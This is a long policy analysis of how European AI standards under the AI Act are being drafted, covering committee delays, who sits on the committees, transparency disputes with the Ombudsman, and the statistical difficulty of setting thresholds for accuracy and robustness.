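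Supporters of separate European texts have good arguments too. The Act protects fundamental rights and has its own definitions, which an international text may not match. Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission whether it was concerned about JTC 21's reliance on ISO standards, given that small companies, academics and civil society are less well represented at ISO.

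JTC 21 used both approaches. Its August 2024 dashboard, which ETUC published, shows that it had already adopted international standards on terminology, risk guidance and the data life cycle. Its own texts on risk management, quality management, trustworthiness, datasets, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were all still at the drafting stage. These covered most of what the Commission had requested. JTC 21 had declined to develop the risk and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

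Logging allows a rough comparison of the international and European routes, because JTC 21 is involved in a text on each. The international text, ISO/IEC 24970, was due to go out for its enquiry vote in November 2025, and ETUC listed it as in enquiry that December. The European draft followed in May 2026. The international route was about six months faster, but the European draft was harder to write, since it began as part of a much larger document and had to match the Act's articles.

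In October 2025, after CEN and CENELEC suspended their usual consensus process, the international committee SC 42 rejected the parallel development of two standards for the Act. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US and others opposed European leadership of the work. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, European working groups then struggled to maintain momentum while they waited to learn whether their drafts would continue as European-only texts. JTC 21 lost some of its outside help as a result of measures meant to save time.

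The dispute fits the war of attrition only loosely, because JTC 21 chose to write its own text, which required extra drafting, rather than spend years deadlocked over whose text to use. For management systems, it wrote EN 18286 for the Act, and in November 2025 it also sent ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry for adoption as a European standard. Like the modem standard's two protocols, this compromise avoids a fight, but a company that wants both the legal benefit in Europe and a certificate that customers recognise elsewhere may have to follow two documents.

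### Opposed or overloaded?

Smith, who was the editor of the quality management project, lists several causes of delay besides the difficulty of reaching consensus. If he is right, the committee could have been late even if all its members had wanted the same thing.

Delays caused by conflict should look different from delays caused by overload. A committee in conflict has a draft and many objections to it, while an overloaded committee may not have a draft at all. JTC 21 has examples of both.

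The delay to the risk management standard looks more like the result of conflicting interests. By September 2024 the working group had set up three subgroups, on terminology, acceptable risk, and fitting the standard to existing frameworks. Fifteen months later it was still working through the requests to reconsider the text. Manufacturers and the people their products might harm have opposing interests in how much risk is acceptable. But the question is also hard to answer, so some of the requests may have come from experts trying to solve the problem rather than companies protecting a position. The same group agreed unanimously on quality management, so its members did not oppose everything.

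The delays to the datasets and bias standards look more like the result of overload than of conflict. In December 2025 neither project had a working draft out, and ETUC's entry on datasets included the note "More contributions needed." The 2024 dashboard lists the same editor for both. The conformity assessment project had to restart its editorial team. A lack of contributions doesn't rule out conflict, because people can also stay away when they don't want a standard to exist, but staying away is a poor way to win an argument about the content. The cybersecurity draft had a different problem, as it was rewritten after the Commission's review.

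Conflict therefore seems a likely cause of delay for risk management, but less likely for several of the other requested standards. This roughly matches Simcoe's results, in which conflict added months to a process that was slowing down anyway.

Low stakes can also stall a standard. Farrell and Simcoe note that when participants have too little to gain, nobody may be willing to bear the cost of taking part. IEEE's ethics projects had no law behind them, and nobody on the committee that dissolved the facial analysis group objected to ending it. Giving a standard legal force can draw more companies into the work, but it also gives them more to fight about.

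## Do standards committees have the experts and companies they need?

In November 2025, Commission officials blamed JTC 21's delays on a shortage of technical expertise, at a meeting for which around 200 people from 22 European countries had registered, according to ETUC. JTC 21 did not lack members, but a large committee can still have too few people who know how AI systems work and fail, or who can turn that knowledge into clauses an auditor can check. It can also lack people who speak for those the systems will affect, such as job applicants or patients. One person rarely covers all of this. For example, a veteran of ISO committees may know how to write requirements but never have trained a model.

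### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, adding others whom colleagues had named in posts, and finding a few more through conference profiles. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

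The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and the researchers could not confirm everyone's membership. It probably also overrepresents consultants, although the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from it.

The European Commission has cited a survey with nearly the opposite result, a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent its members in March 2025. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, however, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority.

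The membership may have changed in between, but the difference could also come from how members were categorized. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 65 of the 143 people belonged to neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independents, that group would have grown to 72, a majority, without anyone joining or leaving. Members who care about inclusiveness were also probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

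JTC 21 circulated the survey results internally in August 2025. The survey's topics are public and include members' experience of standards work, the time they spend on it, and how well they know the AI Act and fundamental rights. The answers would be the best available evidence on whether the committee is short of drafters, but only its members and the Commission can see them.

The national committees matter at least as much, because national bodies cast the votes on European standards. A few of these committees publish lists of their members, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted those members too.

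| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, members identified online | 143 | 38%, plus 17% from consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

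If these figures are roughly right, civil society makes up a larger share of the people who discuss drafts in JTC 21 than of the people who decide how France or Britain votes on them.

EU law partly compensates for this by funding four organisations to represent small businesses (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC). They have no vote, but according to CEN and CENELEC (2026), they observe the technical committees, take part in working groups with the same rights as other experts, and can comment during both the enquiry and the formal vote. They can also file an opinion that every voter sees while the ballot is open. The shortcut that CEN and CENELEC introduced in October 2025, which skips the formal vote, would remove one of their two chances to comment.

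They do have some influence, though. SBS provides the convenor of the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But the Commission says ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

### Two hundred members and a few authors

An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work, but that "it is maximum five" who wrote the standards. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it fits the appeal for more contributions to JTC 21's datasets project.

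The Commission's review of the drafts in February 2025 also suggests a shortage of drafters. About a dozen officials read all of JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act against a checklist, which included whether each standard was clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests were reproducible. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. An AI specialist could help with the level of detail, but the other problems call for someone skilled at planning a set of documents and keeping them consistent.

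So the officials who blamed a lack of technical expertise may have been describing two shortages, of AI expertise and of skill in writing standards, which need different remedies. JTC 21 could recruit more AI engineers and still produce badly structured drafts, at least until the engineers learned how to write standards. AFNOR, the French standards body, is preparing EU-funded training for current and prospective members of JTC 21. At SC 42, Canada proposed "lowering friction to participation" in April 2025, and the committee then surveyed its members on how they bring in newcomers, as ETUC reported.

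A shortage of drafters also gives more influence to anyone who brings a draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on AI risk can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. The other members may accept the text because nobody else has written one.

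### What a seat costs

Time is the largest burden on experts. By September 2025, the committee draft on risk management had received more than 1,300 comments, and the one on quality management more than 1,100. If a working group spent only five minutes on each risk management comment, it would need 108 hours of meetings, or nearly three working weeks, not counting time for redrafting. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that consolidating feedback while actively participating in meetings was a full-time job. According to ETUC, JTC 21 published advice in March 2025 to help experts manage the stress of heavy workloads.

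Members usually pay a fee to their national body and cover their own travel. JTC 21 has recently held plenaries in Dublin, Turin and Copenhagen. SC 42 held its October 2025 plenary in Sydney, and none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter attended in person (ETUC). The four EU-funded organisations also have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that working at both levels would require twice the resources.

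These costs hardly matter to a multinational, which can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of what an AI start-up spends on standards work, and the 2002 figure of $50,000 a year for each standards body was for medium to large companies. But an engineer who gives one day a week to a committee uses 2% of a ten-person start-up's working time, while a company with 100,000 employees can assign four people full time and use only 0.004%.

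The EU pays average annual grants of €1.65 million to SBS, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. These grants have to cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation law found that EU funding offset most of the organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant can cover the meetings an organisation attends but be too small for it to attend others.

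Newcomers also lose time learning the system. One expert from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. The Commission's original deadline gave JTC 21 about 23 months, so someone who joined on the first day and waited that long would have spent more than a third of the time without the documents.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) describes similar barriers. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed JTC 21 experts and civil society groups, and ran workshops and polls. Most of the experts described prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time required, an opaque and complex process, and the dominance of industry voices. The sample was small, partly because the institute had trouble finding out who was on the committee. The report came out two months before the Commission formally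 requested the standards, so it describes JTC 21 at the start of its work, before groups such as Equinet and 5Rights were attending its meetings.

At the institute's workshop for civil society, few participants felt confident enough to contribute actively, because they were unfamiliar with European standards and AI. Travel funding would not have solved this problem. The institute suggested funding more kinds of organisation, giving more grants to individual experts, and setting up a central hub to support them. The hub seems especially useful because newcomers could use it to learn from experienced members.

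But it doubted that wider participation would be enough. For example, the Commission's original proposal required an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. A civil rights lawyer on the committee could explain who suffers when a system makes mistakes, but neither the lawyer nor the engineers have a mandate to decide how many mistakes society should accept.

### Frontier developers and safety researchers

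Some of the companies that build the most advanced AI models send employees to standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, two from Amazon, at least one from Google, and four each from IBM and Huawei. Meta appears on the British national committee. SC 42's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and its working group leaders included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia.

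The investigation does not mention OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI. This is only weak evidence that they were absent, because its list was partial and is now almost two years old. They would also have had little reason to take part, because the Commission's request to JTC 21 leaves out general-purpose models. All three companies signed the code of practice that does cover those models, so staying away from JTC 21 would not mean they would ignore a standard written for their own products.

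A company's presence on a committee doesn't guarantee that its knowledge reaches the committee, either. Large technology companies employ standards specialists, who may draft standards well but may never have tested one of their employer's models. Counting the companies on a committee is therefore a better way to judge who has influence than what the committee knows.

Even less is known about AI safety researchers. There is no public count of them on JTC 21 or SC 42, though some of the 23 academics and think-tank staff in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample may work on safety. ETUC's list of civil society groups at the Copenhagen meeting includes only one organisation that works mainly on the risks of advanced AI. This is SaferAI, a French non-profit, whose representatives came as part of their national delegations. Other groups on the list include Equinet, a network of equality bodies,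 and 5Rights, which works on children's rights.

Not many people test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and most of them work at AI companies, a few non-profits or government AI security institutes. Serving on a standards committee takes time away from that testing.

### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Researchers also have to accept the confidentiality rules. Under CEN and CENELEC's regulations, members should not share working documents outside the bodies involved. Contributors assign the rights to exploit their text, and can keep using it only if this doesn't harm the common work. The code of conduct also restricts them from revealing who else took part. An academic on JTC 21 therefore can't send a draft clause to the colleague who knows the subject best, or publish a paper on its flaws.

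This probably keeps some researchers away, since their careers depend on publishing, but nobody seems to have surveyed those who declined to join. The rules still allow some publication. For example, Marion Ho-Dac and Cécile Pellegrini, two law academics who are JTC 21 experts, co-edited a free guide to complying with the AI Act. Outsiders can also comment on a draft during the public enquiry, though the working group has settled most of the text by then.

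Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on policy. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry on 26 September.

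The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official data on who employed the experts. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. The Commission also argued that it had to refuse access to minutes and drafts. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission said this did not cover drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

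The Commission's answer on conflicts of interest is partly convincing. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict, and the same rule at JTC 21 would exclude every company that makes AI systems. But consultants could name their clients and stay on the committee. The Commission responded to the request for a published list of employers only by saying that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, though such a list wouldn't reveal any of the text they sell.

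The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation, and seven Commission officials are registered as observers at JTC 21. It is hard to see how these officials can judge the balance of interests if they don't know whom the experts work for.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to include more groups, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

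The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their standards was meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. She announced the request two days later (European Ombudsman).

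The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions, and they come late for the current standards, but they could still affect its next requests for standards. The Commission sets the terms of these requests and already asks CEN and CENELEC to report on representation, so it could also ask them to publish the share of experts from each kind of employer.

### Dominated, uninformed or too big?

People who know JTC 21 well disagree about what is wrong with it. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks large technology companies dominate it. Commission officials think it lacks technical experts. Adam Leon Smith says the delay is partly because such a large and mixed committee has difficulty agreeing.

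There is good evidence that large companies have more influence than their share of seats suggests. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but can still influence how the national committee reaches it and how forcefully the delegation argues for it.

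But these companies do not always win, though one dispute suggests they can delay a decision. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the US and large technology companies had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, but the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies caused such delays on purpose because they preferred to work at ISO, but the Observatory's investigation offers no documents to support this.

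The number of comments alone is also a poor explanation for the delay. The risk management draft received only about a fifth more comments than the same working group's quality management draft, but took seven months longer to reach its enquiry. The extra time must be due mainly to what the comments were about, or to who was available to resolve them.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If industry dominates, proposals from company employees should succeed more often than equally detailed ones from other members, and the finished standards should resemble the companies' existing policies. If the committee is too big, larger working groups should be slower than smaller ones with similar subjects. If the committee lacks knowledge, drafts should improve noticeably after specialists join. An anonymised record of each comment, the commenter's type of employer and the group's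 decision would be enough to begin testing these predictions. When Simcoe studied the IETF, he had public records of who took part, but outsiders have nothing similar for JTC 21.

The uneven progress of the drafts is the best evidence so far for a lack of knowledge. In 2025, JTC 21 split its trustworthiness standard in two because the parts on logging, transparency and human oversight were more advanced than those on accuracy and robustness. That gap could mean that the committee has too few people who know how to test AI systems, or that it has the right people but they have no reliable test to offer. One way to find out is to check whether laboratories outside the committee already have a method that gives consistent results. If they do, JTC 21 needs to recruit the people who use it.

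## Can the properties that AI standards demand be measured?

Laboratories have many tests for accuracy and robustness, but most cover only one kind of system and one kind of failure. To write a performance standard, drafters have to define the property, describe a test that different laboratories can repeat with similar results, show that the result predicts what happens in real use, and set a justifiable threshold.

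Climbing ropes meet all four conditions. The property is the ability to hold a falling climber. Under EN 892, the European standard, a laboratory drops an 80-kilogram mass on a single rope from a fixed height over a fixed edge, so another laboratory can repeat the test. The drop is harsher than nearly all real falls, which links the result to actual climbing. The rope must survive five drops, and that number is easy to defend because few climbers take even one fall that hard.

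Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it contains no metric, test or number. EU product laws normally leave such detail to standards. Even so, the word "appropriate" is too vague under the EU's own guidelines. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) points out that these guidelines also expect a requirement to be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance when no standard exists.

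Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

### An accurate system that finds nothing

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. In its request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission uses the word more broadly, to mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with the statistical measure. Accuracy in this broader sense depends on the task, so somebody has to choose measures for each task.

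Developers choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that these choices are partly about values, even when they look technical. The paper's main example is an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a system could get a similar score by classifying everyone as healthy.

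Suppose 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma. The table compares that useless system with two invented detectors. Detector A finds 90% of melanomas and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Detector B finds 98% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of healthy people.

| System | Melanomas found, out of 200 | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
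| Detector A | 180 | 4,990 | 95.0% |
| Detector B | 196 | 9,980 | 90.0% |

The useless system has the best accuracy because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. Choosing between the two detectors is harder because B finds 16 more melanomas than A but gives false alarms to 4,990 more healthy people, about 312 for each extra melanoma found. Patients and hospital managers might disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and more testing would not settle their disagreement.

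The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where people use the detector. In this population, fewer than 4% of A's alarms are correct. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has melanoma, about two-thirds would be correct, even if A's detection rates stayed the same. A test on clinic patients would therefore greatly overstate how often the app's alarms are correct for the general public.

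Repeatability is the easiest of the four conditions for accuracy to meet. Two laboratories using the same metric and data should get similar results. For systems whose outputs vary from run to run, Bisconti and Galisai propose that a laboratory first fix the random seeds and software versions to get a baseline, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the result changes.

The threshold is the hardest part to set. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across fields, and that European standards bodies typically avoid hard value questions. They expect the accuracy standard to tell providers how to choose and document their measures, but to leave the choice to the providers and, eventually, the enforcement authorities. If they are right, the published standard will not include a test of whether a system is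 accurate enough.

This argument shows that measurement alone cannot set a threshold, but people still can. The EU's common specifications for HIV tests contain thresholds, even though a missed infection and a false alarm also have very different consequences. Unlike the Commission, which set those thresholds, a committee that covers hiring, policing and medical scans in one document has no authority to pick a number and no earlier specifications to build on.

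### Robust in what respect, and against what?

Robustness has a less settled meaning than accuracy. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions from image recognition alone that include good results on unseen test images, stable results on blurred or noisy ones, and resistance to deliberate attacks. Researchers who work on text may instead ask whether a classification stays the same when a few words are replaced. A technical report on neural networks, the only international document on robustness that the EU had adopted at the time, describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no laboratory could test.

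Tamponi and colleagues divide the problem into two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A developer first decides which aspect of performance has to stay stable. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, it matters most that nothing harmful gets through, even if the filter excludes some harmless videos. A shop looking for shoplifters may prefer extra false alarms to missed thefts. The developer then decides which changes the system must withstand. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist's forecast. A system that reads hospital scans has to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses.

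Both answers together make it possible to write a repeatable test. For example, a standard for scan-reading software could require a laboratory to run it on images from five scanner models and measure how far the detection rate falls. The results are a weaker guide to real use, because artificial blur may not resemble the blur from a dirty lens, and a hospital may use a scanner model that wasn't tested. The acceptable fall in performance depends on the harm a missed diagnosis would do, so robustness has the same threshold problem as accuracy.

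A common shortcut is to report a model's score on held-out test data as evidence of robustness. The newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for* (EU AI Regulation Decoded) rejects this because the test data share the training data's collection process and assumptions. Article 15 also requires resilience to faults in a system's surroundings, such as a broken data feed, and testing the model alone cannot establish that.

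Accuracy and resistance to attack can also conflict. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, improved accuracy but made some models more vulnerable to attack. A model might therefore be able to meet a demanding threshold for either property but not for both at once.

SC 42 has continued to add methods. The next document in its neural network series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, sets out a statistical methodology for assessing robustness. In February 2026, ETUC listed it as under final ballot until 27 April. Tamponi and colleagues had doubted that one such addition could supply enough detail for so many different uses, and the document covers only neural networks. Still, it suggests that committees can agree on how to measure something before they agree on what result is good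 enough.

### Would sector standards solve the problem?

Tamponi and colleagues favour the same layered approach as Bisconti and Galisai, in which general standards define the methods and each sector sets its own thresholds. For instance, a clinical standard could require a system's confidence estimates to be reliable for every demographic group, and a rail standard could use the same family of tests with different limits. Tamponi and colleagues would also add a public repository of tests and benchmarks that providers could contribute to, so that the methods stay current between editions of the standards.

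Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are less hopeful, doubting that even standards for particular tasks, such as computer vision, will give explicit guidance on value choices. But a single task can span several sectors. Computer vision covers both tumour detection and counting cars, and no threshold could suit both, whereas a medical committee can at least discuss one kind of harm.

The layered approach should work best in sectors that already discuss error rates in numbers, such as healthcare, where SC 42 has started or proposed several projects, including an evaluation framework for the safety and reliability of generative AI. Hiring is harder, because employers, rejected applicants and regulators have no comparable tradition of agreeing on how many wrong rejections are acceptable. The approach would also require more committees, each needing its own experts and having its own conflicts. Where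 nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and monitoring for early signs of harm, which gives the sector some evidence for setting a threshold later.

### Where the accuracy and robustness drafts went

JTC 21's work on accuracy and robustness began in March 2024 as part of a single project, CEN's trustworthiness framework. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an appeal for experts in both properties, the framework was meant to address five of the ten subjects in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

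In May 2025, accuracy and robustness became Part 2 of the framework. The scope in CEN's project entry included "a method to contextualize" the general requirements for particular fields or applications, which is close to what the layered approach needs. By November, the scope no longer included that method. According to ETUC, the new version covered only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and was not specific to any sector.

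The working group circulated a revised draft in December, dealt with the remaining requests to reconsider it on 28 and 30 January 2026, and was about to send the final version to the Commission for the check that precedes an enquiry, according to ETUC. The enquiry planned for 11 February does not seem to have opened. By July, Part 2 of the series was about transparency, and accuracy and robustness were not on Luxembourg's list of major projects.

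They had not been dropped, as the German standards body's catalogue gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of two new projects, CEN's Part 4 on accuracy and CEN's Part 5 on robustness. The same working group is responsible for both. The scope of CEN's Part 4 is worded almost the same as the old Part 2's, and it still does not mention a method for adapting the requirements to a sector.

The entries don't include a reason for the split. It may have been administrative, since the framework now has five parts, one for each subject in the Commission's request. Or the Commission may have found problems in its check, as it did with the cybersecurity draft. The split could save time, because the accuracy part no longer has to wait for the robustness part and the working group can presumably reuse its January text. But the work has stalled. The Commission first wanted these standards by April 2025,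 and there is no sign that either part has reached its enquiry. The new start date makes the work look more recent than it is, as it did with IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias.

The renumbering has also left some confusing records. CEN's entry for the old Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, although the scope it gives is about transparency. The entry lists a German edition of the draft dated January 2027, which a company could order expecting accuracy tests. A robustness guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers readers to prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard on robustness.

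*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules left the core duties unchanged. On CEN-CENELEC's ordinary 43-week schedule, both parts would have to enter the enquiry stage by early February 2027 to finish by the new deadline, 2 December 2027. That leaves no time to answer comments or for the Commission to cite the standards in the Official Journal.

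### What 30,000 clean trials can show

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. If a system fails on a share *p* of its inputs, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the laboratory sees no failures in *n* tests, it can calculate how high the failure rate *p* could plausibly be. The usual method is to find the rate at which there would be no failures only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small failure rates *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound.

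To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the laboratory needs about 47,000 trials.

This test can also fail good systems. A system that fails on 1 input in 20,000 is twice as reliable as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 inputs. A longer test that allows a few failures would pass more of these good systems, but it costs more to run. Providers and consumer groups can therefore end up negotiating even the statistics, because providers worry about failing a good system and consumer groups worry about passing a bad one.

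The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the inputs resemble those in real use. Trials in AI tests are often not independent, because it is easy to generate many versions of the same question. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios, each reworded 300 times. If the system treats every wording of a scenario alike, the laboratory has effectively run only 100 trials. The upper bound is then about 3%, which is 300 times the limit.

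Changing inputs break both assumptions. If a hospital buys a new scanner that soon produces 1% of its images, and the system fails on 10% of those, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. No number of further trials on the old images would reveal this. The failures are also related because they share a cause, so they can all begin on the day the scanner arrives.

Attackers are a harder problem because they look for failures and learn from each attempt. If one input in a million defeats a system, a laboratory that runs 30,000 random trials has only about a 3% chance of finding one. An attacker who can automatically try three million inputs has a 95% chance, and can then reuse the successful input, which brings the failure rate under attack close to 100%, whatever the laboratory's bound was. This is one reason the search method and effort matter so much in security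 tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities in advanced models.

An update can make the result obsolete too, because the trials tested the previous version. Bisconti and Galisai note that repeating a full evaluation after every change may be too expensive. They want standards to specify which changes require a formal reassessment and which the provider can handle through monitoring or periodic tests. If a provider fixes the failures it finds and reruns the same inputs, the second result is weaker evidence because the developers have already seen them.

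### The longer record in functional safety

Functional safety engineers faced this problem long before the AI Act. They work on systems that have to act correctly to prevent harm, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. Their general standard, IEC 61508, first appeared in the late 1990s, and a second edition followed in 2010.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels with numerical targets. For a function that acts only when needed, the strictest level requires an average probability of failure below 1 in 10,000. For a function that works continuously, the same level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the same calculation as before, a laboratory would need 300 million hours of operation without a failure to demonstrate that rate, or about 34,000 years with one machine.

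Engineers support such figures with more than tests of the finished system. For hardware, they can estimate the failure rate from data on the components. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from mistakes in specification or design. IEC 61508 therefore controls them mainly through the development process, recommending techniques for specifying, designing and checking software, with stricter recommendations at higher safety integrity levels. An annex allows a statistical argument for existing software, with figures that match the 30,000-trial example, but only if the trials are independent and the test inputs follow the same distribution as in real use, conditions that AI systems often fail to meet.

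The 2010 edition says very little about AI. A table of software design techniques lists artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" at the three stricter levels. A developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor, and the entry does not ban AI from safety systems in general. But the edition contains no method for showing that a machine-learning component is safe enough.

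ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply one. SC 42 works on functional safety in a joint group with IEC's SC 65A, the subcommittee behind IEC 61508, according to Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2025). A 2024 list by Portail Qualité already included TS 22440 as an approved project. The series has since grown to three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples, and was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

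That is not necessarily late, since three years is a normal time for an ISO/IEC document. But even the part with the requirements will be a Technical Specification, not a full standard. This group brings together the two committees with the most relevant experience, so the choice of a Technical Specification probably reflects immature methods more than a lack of experts, although the catalogue entries don't include a reason.

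### Do process standards finish first because they avoid measurement?

The overall pattern fits that explanation, since EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 were finished while work on accuracy and robustness started again. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. That would supersede the "Not Harmonized" label in CEN's June catalogue and make EN 18286, a process standard, the first standard to give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act.

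The trustworthiness framework is a closer comparison, because one working group drafted all five parts. The logging part reached its enquiry in May 2026, before accuracy and robustness had become separate projects. Checking a system's logs does not require deciding how accurate the system should be.

Process standards can also run into difficulty. The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry vote in January 2026. ETUC reported that it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the population-weighted count, and that it received 1,288 comments. The failure also ruled out the shortcut to publication. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in early March, and the revised text passed its formal vote in June.

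EN 18286 was therefore contested, but the group repaired it within months. Drafters can often settle an argument about a duty by rewording it or limiting who has to follow it. An argument about whether a test predicts real failures may require an experiment, which rewording and further meetings can't replace. This would explain why drafters can repair process standards faster, though one repaired draft is only weak evidence.

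Other cases don't fit a simple division between process and performance. JTC 21's risk management standard and IEEE's project on nudging have been slow, even though both are mainly about process. Meanwhile, IEEE finished a standard with testable levels of transparency, and SC 42 has published methods for assessing robustness. A better explanation is that committees can agree on duties and ways of measuring, but have much more trouble agreeing on pass marks. The risk management standard fits this explanation because deciding how much risk is acceptable means setting a threshold, even without a number.

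Bisconti and Galisai argue that an auditable process is valuable in itself, in reply to the usual criticism that a company can follow every step of a process standard and still sell a bad system. Good logs let investigators reconstruct an accident, a record of changes shows when a system needs another test, and documents in a common format let an assessor compare providers. The AI Act's documentation rules already require providers to list their accuracy measures, justify them, and give the expected accuracy for relevant groups of people. Because the justification is in writing, a regulator can more easily challenge a poor one.

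A small trial offers some support for this reply. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to examine and improve a facial emotion recognition system from an interactive art installation. The data initially contained too little information on race and age for them to judge whether the system treated groups fairly, so they obtained better data and rebuilt the model. The new version was more accurate, and they judged that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

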